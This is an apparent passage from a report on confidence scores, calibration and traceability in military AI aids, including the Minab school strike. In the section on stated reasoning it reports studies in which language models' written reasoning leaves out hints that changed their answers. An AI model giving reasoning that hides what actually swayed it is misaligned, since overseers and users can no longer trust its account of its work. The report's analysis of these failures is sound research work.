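The tractor in the earlier example was missing from the classifier's list. Shaya studied a less extreme case, in which a network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types at a steep radar angle, and of ten other types only at an angle 45 degrees away. When tested on steep-angle images of those ten types, the network identified 9% correctly and mislabelled 89.5% as one of the other 30.

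When none of the 40 types had training images at the steep angle, accuracy was 22.4%. Adding those images for most types had therefore made the network worse at recognising the types that still lacked them. It was right about 69% of the time on the 30 familiar types, so a tester who checked only those would have thought it was working fairly well. Shaya describes the wrong names as confident identifications, but the experiment recorded only labels, not confidence scores, so it doesn't show how confident the network was.

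A vehicle that the enemy introduces during the war is an even harder case, because its name isn't on the aid's list. Every name the aid can give will be wrong, and correcting the confidence scores can't make any of them right.

### Decoys and other deception

An enemy, unlike fog, has reason to look for objects that receive a high score but are not what they seem. Suppose that in testing, 95 of every 100 vehicles scored at 0.95 were tanks. If the enemy adds 95 inflatable tanks with the same score to 100 such vehicles in the field, only 95 of the 195 objects are tanks, or 49%. The classifier has done what its developers trained it to do, since a good decoy looks like a tank. The enemy can also put nets over real tanks so that they score too low to appear on the screen.

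*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, lists jamming and adversarial perturbations among the things a system must withstand. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to alter the model's output. Shaya's results suggest an easier way to cause errors. If a recogniser relies on the ground around a vehicle, parking the vehicle on different ground may be enough to mislead it.

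Deception can also spoil the records that developers would use to correct the scores. If a unit strikes a decoy and an analyst viewing the wreckage from above records a destroyed tank, the alert counts as a success. Developers who recalibrate on such records will leave the score at 0.95. Armed forces rarely publish how their aids score decoys, so outsiders can say little about how large the effect is.

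### Scores that pass through several models

Requiring two models to agree can reduce these problems, but how much depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two aids each catch 90% of hostile vehicles and wrongly flag 10% of the others, on the road where 5% of vehicles are hostile. If their errors are independent, both aids flag 81% of hostile vehicles and 1% of the others, and a joint alarm is right 81% of the time. If the second aid always repeats the first one's answer, a joint alarm is right 32% of the time, the same as with one aid.

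Even a partial link between the two aids' errors makes a joint alarm much less reliable. If the second aid repeats half of the first one's false alarms, both wrongly flag the same 5% of harmless vehicles. If they still jointly catch 81% of hostile vehicles, a joint alarm is right only about 46% of the time. Two models' errors can easily be linked in this way if the models were trained on the same footage, use the same camera or look up the same outdated database record. Pairing a radar with a video camera is better than pairing two video classifiers, because an inflatable tank that resembles a real one on one sensor may not on the other.

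One model's output can also be another model's input. If the first model passes on the label "tank" without its confidence score, the second model's score leaves out the chance that the label is wrong. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, argues that such errors add up along the targeting cycle. The mechanism is plausible, but the article's list of incidents mixes machine-learning failures with others, such as the wrong coordinates in the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz. The list is therefore poor evidence of how often classifier errors build up.

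### Recognising unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

One remedy is a second program that checks whether an input resembles the training data. It might use the network's internal numbers to measure the distance between the new image and the nearest training images, or check whether the raw class numbers are unusually low overall. If the image seems unfamiliar, the aid can lower its score, or decline to answer and pass the case to a person.

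Such a program could detect fog or an unfamiliar vehicle. It is much less useful against a good decoy, which is designed to resemble the training images. It also can't detect a changed base rate from a single image, because each vehicle looks familiar and only the mix of vehicles has changed.

Sometimes a simple rule is enough to flag a likely error. Shaya proposes comparing the angle of a radar image with the angles in the library for each candidate vehicle, and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The radar already records its angle, so this doesn't require a better network. Ngu and colleagues instead used learned rules to discard likely errors, such as overlapping boxes for a pedestrian and a vehicle. On the hardest weather test, this raised the share of the clear-weather model's detections that were correct from 16% to 54%. But the share of objects it found fell from 14%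 to 13%, so an operator would have seen fewer false detections, but most objects would still have been missing from the screen.

When an aid abstains, an analyst has to make the identification instead. If it abstains on 300 of 1,000 vehicles and the analyst needs a minute for each, the unit has five hours of extra work. Unless another sensor is available, the analyst may be working from the same foggy image and do no better than the aid. Under time pressure, a unit will be tempted to lower the confidence threshold for an automatic answer, which is most dangerous when conditions have changed and the aid abstains often.

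Developers can also try to make confidence scores more reliable when conditions change. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, half of them medical, and tested them under real changes of scanner, place, population or image type. Calibration improved when they averaged several models or started from a large pretrained model. For single models, including a few unrelated images when fitting the correction to the scores also helped. Recent methods designed for shifted data were not reliably better than simple ones. Improving calibration on shifted data often made it worse on familiar data, so an army may have to decide which matters more.

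Fang and colleagues adapted the detector itself to new places using weak supervision, meaning labels less detailed than the usual boxes. This improved a standard measure of detection by 4–23% over training on the original data alone. The method still requires images from the new place, which may be hard to collect before the first patrol.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a set of labels instead of one and guarantees how often the set will contain the right label. The developer first chooses a tolerable miss rate, say 10%, and takes 99 labelled vehicles that the model has not trained on. For each one, the developer computes

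s = 1 − (the score the model gave to the correct class)

and sorts the results from smallest to largest. The 90th value becomes the cut-off, q. (With n examples and a miss rate of α, it is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.) For a new vehicle, the aid displays every class for which 1 − score is no larger than q. If q is 0.87, it displays every class with a score of at least 0.13. The vehicle that scored 0.81 for tank, 0.15 for lorry and 0.04 for car would appear as "tank or lorry". The guarantee is

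P(the set contains the correct class) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 vehicles (the 99 examples and the new one) is equally likely. The new vehicle's s is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The scores don't have to be calibrated and the model doesn't have to be good, although a bad model will often produce sets too large to be useful.

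The guarantee is an average over all vehicles. If nine vehicles in ten were in open desert and the rest were at the edge of a wood, an aid could include the right class for 95% of the desert vehicles and only 45% of the others, and still reach 90% overall.

Exchangeability fails in war because the order of events matters. Developers collect the 99 examples in summer, and the aid is used on the hundredth vehicle in winter, after the front has moved. The enemy also reacts, so the hundredth vehicle's appearance depends partly on what happened to the earlier ones. Some variants of the method allow for change, but they need information that is scarce in war. One gives more weight to examples that resemble the new conditions, which requires knowing how the conditions differ. Another adjusts the cut-off after each mistake, which requires someone to find out the correct answer quickly.

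A separate cut-off for each class still works when the base rate changes, as long as the vehicles look the same as before. But it guarantees only that the aid will include "hostile" for, say, 90% of hostile vehicles. The aid in the base-rate example already catches 90% of them, yet 68% of its alarms on the supply road are false.

### Confidence in generative models

Confidence scores are harder to check when there is no known correct answer, as with many outputs of generative models. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) accepts that reliability tests suit classifiers of enemy vehicles, but argues that a plan can fail despite being the best one available, or succeed despite poor reasoning. A headquarters may also never collect enough similar forecasts of enemy intent to check the percentages attached to them.

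Some questions put to language models have a correct answer, and developers can extract a confidence score for these in several ways. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token, so its probabilities apply to particular wordings. Suppose a model answering a question about when a bridge will reopen gives a probability of 0.4 to "by Tuesday", 0.3 to "on Tuesday" and 0.2 to "Tuesday". No single wording reaches 0.5, but the three mean nearly the same thing and together add up to 0.9. That total is still a raw score, not a calibrated probability. Token probabilities work best when the model must choose from a few fixed answers, such as yes or no, because developers can then recalibrate them like a classifier's scores.

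Users can also ask the model how sure it is, but Roitman describes the poor record of such statements. A model that writes "likely" in an intelligence summary may be imitating the style of these summaries rather than using the word as ICD 203 defines it.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Wide disagreement is good reason to doubt the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, since ten answers from one model share the same training data and can repeat the same mistake, like the two linked vehicle aids. Rewording the question makes the check a little stricter. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, includes a test of whether a model's decision stays the same when the wording or the order of the options changes. A model that consistently holds a false belief could also pass that test.

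Post-training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers that graders prefer, can damage calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before this stage and much less so afterwards. The way tests are graded is one likely reason for overconfidence. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that tests which don't penalise wrong answers give models, and the laboratories training them, an incentive to answer every question. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing scores better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

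The firm's own test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, does penalise wrong answers. It also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the correct answer. In autumn 2026 it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

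This does not mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. If a model with that rate answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, it would get about 18 of the other 30 wrong and leave the rest unanswered, so about 20% of the answers it gave would be wrong. A low rate does not show that a model knows much, either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. Other measures give different figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the earlier GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on the company's own measure from 4.2% to 2% on the day it released the model.

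By these figures, leading models differ enormously in how readily they guess, so replacing the model inside a military aid may change how often the aid makes things up. The rates themselves don't transfer to military tasks, because the questions test recall of facts in areas such as law, health and software. A staff officer is more likely to ask for a summary of forty conflicting reports, some of which the enemy may have planted. A model that rarely guesses on factual questions could still leave the word "unconfirmed" out of that summary.

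The test also doesn't penalize a model for declining to answer, although in a headquarters declining can do harm. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever the evidence of an attack is incomplete would have an excellent hallucination rate but would give the staff no warning.

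## What it takes to trace a recommendation

Traceability is the ability to follow a recommendation back to its data, the model version, the processing steps and the people responsible. An officer who suspects that a summary has omitted the word "unconfirmed" needs it to find the report that contained the word. The United States and NATO have both adopted traceability as a principle, but neither definition explicitly includes all four elements.

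### The American and NATO principles

The US military adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, including that AI be "traceable". According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, this requires that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation. Methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should also be transparent and auditable. An earlier proposal, the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, applied the requirement for understanding only to "technical experts". The adopted wording can include operators and commanders, but it doesn't define who is relevant or how much understanding is appropriate. It also doesn't expressly require a record of each recommendation, so a unit could have well-trained staff and excellent documentation and still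 be unable to find out which video frame led to a strike.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes "explainability and traceability" among its six principles. Applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or its members must have ways to verify, assess and validate them. Unlike the American principle, which concerns what staff understand, NATO's concerns the application itself and explicitly includes testing. Neither principle sets a level that a tester could measure.

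The American principle is formally still in force. The Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2021, and its *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testers, repeats the definition and requires test strategies to show how a system meets all five principles. In October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, still described "Responsible AI" as the department's way of implementing them.

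Its practical weight became less certain in January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), as the department now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that neither names nor withdraws the five principles. The strategy orders the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, and ranks the risk of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment". Its list of "blockers" to remove includes testing and certification but not responsible AI, although Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among them. The strategy discusses responsible AI in a separate passage on ideological tuning and the limits vendors place on lawful use.

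Staffing may be a better guide to practice. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that 29 of 64 planned lines of work were unfinished in April. It also describes a mid-2025 GAO survey of ten AI projects, in which four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the department's tenets for responsible AI. Ten projects can't represent the department's 378 or more, and the survey predates the new strategy. Outsiders may find later changes harder to follow. Vincent reported in November that experts were urging the renamed AI office to publish the kind of information its predecessor supplied.

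NATO created a Data and AI Review Board in 2022 to put its six principles into practice. When it revised its strategy in July 2024, it kept all six and planned common standards, assessment templates and a network of test centres to help apply them.

### Tracing the system, the recommendation and the tests

People use "traceability" for three different tasks, and an army can do one of them well while neglecting the others.

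One task is to trace how a system was built, starting with its data card and model card. A data card describes a dataset, including its source, its purpose, and how people collected and labelled it. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended use, its limits and its test results under various conditions. For the vehicle labeller, the data card might show that all the footage came from desert flights between June and August, and the model card might show that nobody had tested the model in haze. The Department of Defense manual requires test strategies to include both cards. However, the manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it doesn't require cards for the language models in a platform like Maven.

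Data and models change, so developers also need a version history. To be able to recover an old model, they have to keep its trained parameters as well as the training data and code because, as the manual notes, several training runs on the same data can produce different models. They also have to record later conversions, since a drone may carry a compressed copy of the model that gives slightly different scores.

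Cards and version histories describe a system in general. To trace a single recommendation, an investigator needs its particular inputs and their dates, the model version, the processing steps, the score, and what the operator saw and did. The system has to save these details as it runs, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring traceability for the Brazilian armed forces as the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence back to their sources. The design is still conceptual, so there are no results yet.

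The record should also identify the people involved. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) observe in *Integrators at War* that after a failure people commonly blame the design or the user and overlook the integrators, who fit the system into an existing organisation. The article argues that meeting NATO's principles requires keeping developers, integrators and users distinct. It is about decisions to go to war, but the same problem arises with the vehicle labeller. If an integrator set its threshold at 0.5, an inquiry that questions only the programmer and the operator will miss the person who decided how many false alarms to accept.

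The remaining task is to trace requirements to tests. If the labeller must find nine in ten tanks at the edge of a wood, engineers should be able to find the woodland footage they used to test that requirement, the result and the version they tested. If they can't, probably nobody has tested the requirement. When the model changes, they can use the same links to decide which tests to repeat. The manual says that tests of a model "may include" this mapping, but it requires cards.

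### What a trace leaves out

A trace can show that version 3.2 of the labeller gave a particular frame a score of 0.81 for "tank", but not why those pixels produced that score. An explanation, such as a heat map of the parts of the image that affected the score most, is meant to show why. However, the heat map comes from a separate calculation and may give a misleading picture of how the model works. Blanking out the vehicle, as Shaya did with radar images, tests more directly what a network relies on.

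Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. The formula for an aircraft's range is easy to interpret, but nobody can trace its answer without a record of the fuel reading. A large neural network can be traceable but hard to interpret, because engineers can log every input and processing step without understanding what its parameters do.

Auditability means that someone independent can check the records. A log that the vendor can edit, or that only the unit under investigation can open, allows tracing but is a poor basis for an audit. Accountability means that a person has to answer for the decision. If a trace shows that a particular captain confirmed the label after nine seconds, someone still has to ask the captain why, and ask the captain's superiors why the captain had only nine seconds.

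### A trace record for one vehicle alert

The record below is an invented example for the vehicle that scored 0.81 for tank. An operator could use the first seven fields within seconds. The rest matter mainly in a later inquiry.

| Field | Entry | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | This vehicle is a battle tank | Operator |
| Scores | Tank 0.81, lorry 0.15, car 0.04 | Operator |
| Age of image | 4 minutes | Operator |
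| Image quality | Haze; vehicle 30 pixels long | Operator |
| Older records used | Site listed as vehicle depot; last checked 26 months ago | Operator |
| Independent sources | One; both feeds come from the same camera | Operator |
| Tested in these conditions? | No test in haze | Operator |
| Original image | Flight 118, frame 4,417, file fingerprint | Inquiry |
| Camera | Position, altitude, lens angle, estimated error | Inquiry |
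| Model | Labeller 3.2, compressed copy, file fingerprint | Inquiry |
| Processing | Stabilised, cropped, resized; scores not recalibrated | Inquiry |
| Threshold | 0.50; set by the brigade's system administrator on 3 May | Inquiry |
| Documents | Data card 7, model card 3.2, test report 12 | Inquiry |
| Display | Box, label and 0.81; source panel not opened | Inquiry |
| Operator's action | Confirmed after 9 seconds; no comment | Inquiry |
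| Passed on | Target record 88, as "tank", without the score | Inquiry |

A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one pixel of an image will almost certainly change the code. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that the stored frame is the one the model processed, but not that the camera's clock was right or that the tank was real.

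The last three entries would often matter most in an inquiry, and a log that covers only the model would omit them. In this example, the operator never opened the panel that listed the old depot record and the single camera. The commander then received the word "tank" without a score. An investigator with only the model's log would know the score was 0.81, but not that the commander never saw it.

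Answering the question about test conditions requires all three kinds of tracing. To display "no test in haze", the aid needs linked records of the haze in this image, the model version that processed it, and the conditions the testers covered. Without those links, somebody would have to look up the answer by hand, which is impractical during an alert.

### Hard cases for a complete record

A complete log can contain a wrong input. If the aircraft records its position 300 metres off, the trace will repeat the wrong location at every step, and the alert will still count as fully traced on the measure that Braga and colleagues propose. The same applies to an outdated database entry, a danger already noted in connection with Minab. Tracing helps before a decision only if it shows something a person can question, such as the date somebody last checked the entry.

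Sources can also copy one another. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a tank is hidden in a barn, and a report of a tank is four times as likely if it is there as if it isn't. One report raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, or a 50% chance. Three independent reports raise them to 16:1, or 94%. If two of the three reports repeat the first, the chance is still 50%. An aid that records only the last sender of each report will display three sources, so the trace has to go back to the original observation.

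That is difficult when analysts translate or reword reports, or when a language model summarises them. An aid's own output can also be reused as evidence for it. Once the labeller's "tank" is in a target record, a fusion platform may retrieve that record a week later as new support for the same label. Marking which entries came from software would help prevent this, provided the mark is kept when entries are copied.

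If a vendor refuses to disclose its training data, the army can still log each image, version and score, so it can trace individual recommendations. But it can't check whether the test footage overlaps with the training footage, or find out whether mislabelled examples caused a recurring mistake. A data card from the vendor helps a little, although the army has to take its contents on trust. With an open-weight model, the army can keep an exact copy of the parameters, but the developer may still have withheld the training data.

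Finally, the model may change before anyone reviews its recommendation. The Department of War strategy calls for the newest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and for systems whose components are easy to replace. If an inquiry starts six months after a strike, the model, the search software and the display may all have changed. If the new model labels the old image "lorry", that doesn't show what the old model did or whether its answer was reasonable at the time.

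To repeat the old result, investigators need the old parameters, the exact input and the settings of every component. The testing manual calls for the ability to return to earlier versions when problems occur, which also requires keeping those versions. But the manual doesn't cover generative models, which are among the quickest to change. If a model runs on a vendor's servers, the contract must require the vendor to preserve each version. Many language models also generate their words partly at random, so the same version can give different answers to the same question. The saved answer is therefore the primary evidence, and repeated runs can show only how typical it was.

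### When a generative model cites its sources

Without a search tool, a language model generates citations the same way it generates any other text, so it can give a realistic report number for a report that does not exist. Retrieval reduces this problem. Software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds, and the model writes an answer that links to them.

A working link can still lead to a source that doesn't support the claim. Suppose a field report states, "Unconfirmed: driver saw two tracked vehicles near the bridge on Monday." On Thursday a model writes, "Two tanks are at the bridge", and links to that report. The summary omits that the sighting was unconfirmed, calls the tracked vehicles tanks, changes "near the bridge" to "at the bridge" and treats Monday's sighting as current. Models can also attach a link to the wrong sentence, or cite a passage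 for something that came from their training data and isn't in the passage.

Two studies published in 2025 found that such errors were common. Wu and colleagues, in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, checked models' answers to medical questions against the sources they cited. Depending on the model, 50–90% of answers were not fully supported. GPT-4o with web search was among the better systems, but about 30% of its individual statements lacked support. In a study published in October by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists assessed about 3,000 answers about the news from four AI assistants and found serious sourcing problems in 31%.

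These studies tested older models on civilian material, so the percentages don't apply to a current military system. A headquarters could run the same kind of check on its own summaries. Reviewers would split a sample into individual claims, compare each claim with the passage it cites, and count how many are supported. They would also need to look for important reports the summaries left out, since a summary can cite every sentence correctly and still omit the only warning of an attack.

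Retrieval with source links lets an analyst open the report about the bridge and find the mistake in less than a minute. The system can also log which passages it gave the model, so that an investigator can tell whether the search missed a report or the model didn't use it. But the log can't establish which of the available passages shaped the answer.

### When a generative model states its reasoning

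Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, because the model processes it while generating the next words. But parts of the input can also affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint caused them to switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length was not a sign of completeness.

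Stated reasoning can still be useful evidence despite this result. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but it may need to write out the steps of a difficult calculation. Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models more complicated hints and found that their reasoning almost always showed how they had used the hints. Stated reasoning is therefore better evidence for a long fuel calculation than for a judgement that a single phrase in the prompt could have swayed.

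A staff officer might write, "The commander prefers the northern route. Which route should we take?" The model recommends the northern route and lists firm ground, short distance and good cover. To test whether these reasons are complete, the officer can delete the first sentence and ask again several times. If the model now usually recommends the southern route, the commander's preference influenced the first answer, even though it was not among the listed reasons. An investigator can run the same test months later only if the system saved the full prompt and the model version.

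### The cost to operators

Software can save most of the sixteen fields without involving the operator, so full tracing doesn't require putting them all on the screen, which could overload operators with information or slow them down. If each alert produces a 5-kilobyte text record and a 1-megabyte image, 10,000 alerts a day require about 10 gigabytes, which is easy to store at a headquarters. A small drone with a weak radio link may have to keep its records on board, and they will be lost if it is shot down.

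An operator who handles 200 alerts in a shift and spends 30 seconds checking the sources of each will spend 100 minutes on checks. If the aid flags only the 30 alerts with an old record, a single source or an untested condition, and the operator checks only those, the time falls to 15 minutes. The aid has to flag the right alerts, because the operator will rarely examine the other 170 closely. Whether people make better decisions when they see such warnings is a separate question.

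Braga and colleagues propose measuring the time to approval and the share of fully traced recommendations in the same simulated exercise, which would show how much tracing slows approval. Tracing may also help units adopt a system sooner. GAO notes that the Pentagon, in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, expected greater trust to reduce hesitation and so speed up adoption. Faster adoption, however, gives little indication of how quickly an operator can handle an alert.

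Secrecy is a harder problem than storage. An operator may not be cleared to know that a report came from an intercepted phone call. The aid could display "two independent sources" without naming them, but the operator would then have to trust whoever counted them. Someone with the necessary clearance would have to check a sample of the counts.

Warnings also lose their value if they appear on every alert. On a hazy day, "no test in haze" would apply to all 200 alerts, and operators would soon stop reading it. The commander should see that warning before the shift begins, in time to decide whether to use the aid that day.

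## The Minab school strike and the records behind a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. An outdated target record appears to have led to the strike. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

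Published death tolls range from about 150 to about 180. The two lowest figures are also the most recent. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156 civilians, including 120 children, and Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150, including 123 children. In March, Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, gave 168. Iranian officials have said that more than 175 children and teachers died, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)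 gives the highest figure, about 180.

### What public evidence shows

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, dates its separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016. In those years a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and the building gained three entrances for the public. The school also had pink and blue walls and a sports field marked out on its paved yard. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that a play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a website that anyone with an internet connection could have found before the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that Reuters found the site in Iranian business listings.

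The base beside the school was still in use. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, although Stewart and Ali write that archived copies of the school's website show it beside the Guard's compound. Satellite images show at least six precise strikes inside the compound and a seventh on the school. A military label was therefore wrong for the school, though it was right for most of the site. If one record covers a whole compound, a new photograph of missile launchers will seem to confirm the record even if nobody has checked each building.

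The evidence that the missile was American is strong. US officials told The New York Times (2026) that it was a Tomahawk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that only a few US allies have Tomahawks and that neither Iran nor Israel does. But the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us."

### What officials have said about the target record

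The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a database of potential targets, each with a numbered entry. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* cites a person familiar with the preliminary findings, who said Central Command used outdated data from the agency to create the coordinates for the strike. According to Just Security, officers reportedly did not check the data against current imagery.

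At least one analyst had flagged the change in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which covers a CNN report, describes the failure more harshly, as a case of ignored warnings. By the Los Angeles Times account, commanders couldn't have ignored the analyst's note.

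The problem went beyond one entry. The official database dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual entry, and has never been connected to at least two other intelligence databases. Its automated replacement is years late. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 GAO pointed out longstanding deficiencies. An agency spokesperson did not directly address these flaws and instead described its analysts' work as thorough.

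Several checks could still have caught the error. Albergotti explains that a fixed site like this one would probably have been on a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed anything odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

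### An inquiry without a published report

Cooper said on 19 May that the Pentagon was "coming to an end" of its investigation. In July, after more than two dozen senators demanded the findings, a Pentagon official told Reuters it was still going on. That week CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months. Advisers to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had told staff that the findings would not come out before the 3 November elections. They were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

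Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, heise online (2026) reported that the United Nations regards the strike as a war crime.

### The dispute over Maven's role

In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame. They said analysts had missed the school or failed to add it to the database, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. The article appeared a week after news of the formal investigation, so its sources could not have known what the investigators would conclude.

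Bloomberg's September report drew on officials involved in the inquiry. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary by Chinese state television, lists flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI among the causes those officials gave. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

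These accounts can be reconciled. Analysts may have left the entry out of date, and staff may then have skipped a check because they thought Maven would do it. The first failure could happen without AI, while the second would be a case of automation bias, in which people rely on the lack of a warning. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the investigation, so their account of over-reliance deserves more weight than the March denial. But the sources are anonymous and the document they describe is unpublished. Their account also doesn't establish how many staff thought Maven would do the check, or whether any of them handled the school's entry.

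It is also unclear how the site got onto the first day's strike list. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in the strike unclear but says the school was on an AI-generated target list. An AI-generated list could fit with Albergotti's account if software had compiled it from old database entries.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, rejected the idea that AI was picking targets in an October interview that Stan reported. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in one day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the old method took four hours of work per strike, and the new one takes about 14 seconds. Other people may check the targets separately, but a planner with 14 seconds has no time to notice that an image is old. The records have to be checked earlier, by someone who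 knows it is their job.

Software logs could settle much of this dispute by showing what Maven displayed about the site, who opened the entry, and whether anyone requested vetting. Such logs may not exist. After a US strike in Iraq in February 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

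### Which trace fields would have exposed the error

The date of the last imagery is an obvious item to include in a target's record. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old, so they dated from about 2019. A planner who saw that date would have had good reason to ask for a new photograph. But if the other reported dates are right, the fence, the entrances and the sports field were already there in 2019. Even the old images should have revealed a school to anyone who looked closely, unless they were too blurred. Albergotti calls the changes subtle, while Just Security calls them strong visual markers. Deciding which description is fairer would require seeing the images the reviewers used.

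The date of the last human review could have made things worse if people had reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, because the date might then have been recent and reassuring. The field would also have to record what the reviewer examined. A better field would give the date when somebody last confirmed, from evidence, that the building had a military use. The school was separate from the base by 2016, so any correct confirmation would have been at least nine years old by the time of the strike.

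A field for conflicting notes would have exposed the error most directly, because the 2019 note concerned this very change, but only if the two systems had been linked. Without a link, the field would have read "none". A trace would not have led to the note either, because nobody had used the note. The record would therefore also need to list the systems that the software had searched and those it could not reach. A planner who read "No conflicting notes; two databases not searched" could then have asked about those databases.

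If much of the strike list relied on old images, planners would soon have ignored warnings about the images' age. A rule that removes an entry from the list until somebody has checked a recent image would be more reliable than a warning, but it would require enough analysts.

### Whether a confidence score would have helped

It is not publicly known whether Maven showed a score for the school. A score based on the database entry would have repeated the entry's mistake, because it would have measured how well the site matched its record, not whether the record was still correct.

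Developers could lower the score as an entry ages. Suppose that 1% of listed military buildings pass into civilian use each year. After seven years, the chance that an entry is still correct is 0.99 to the seventh power, or about 93%. Among 1,000 entries of that age, about 68 would be wrong. A score of 0.93 would be calibrated, but every entry of that age would have the same score, so it could not distinguish the school's entry from the correct ones.

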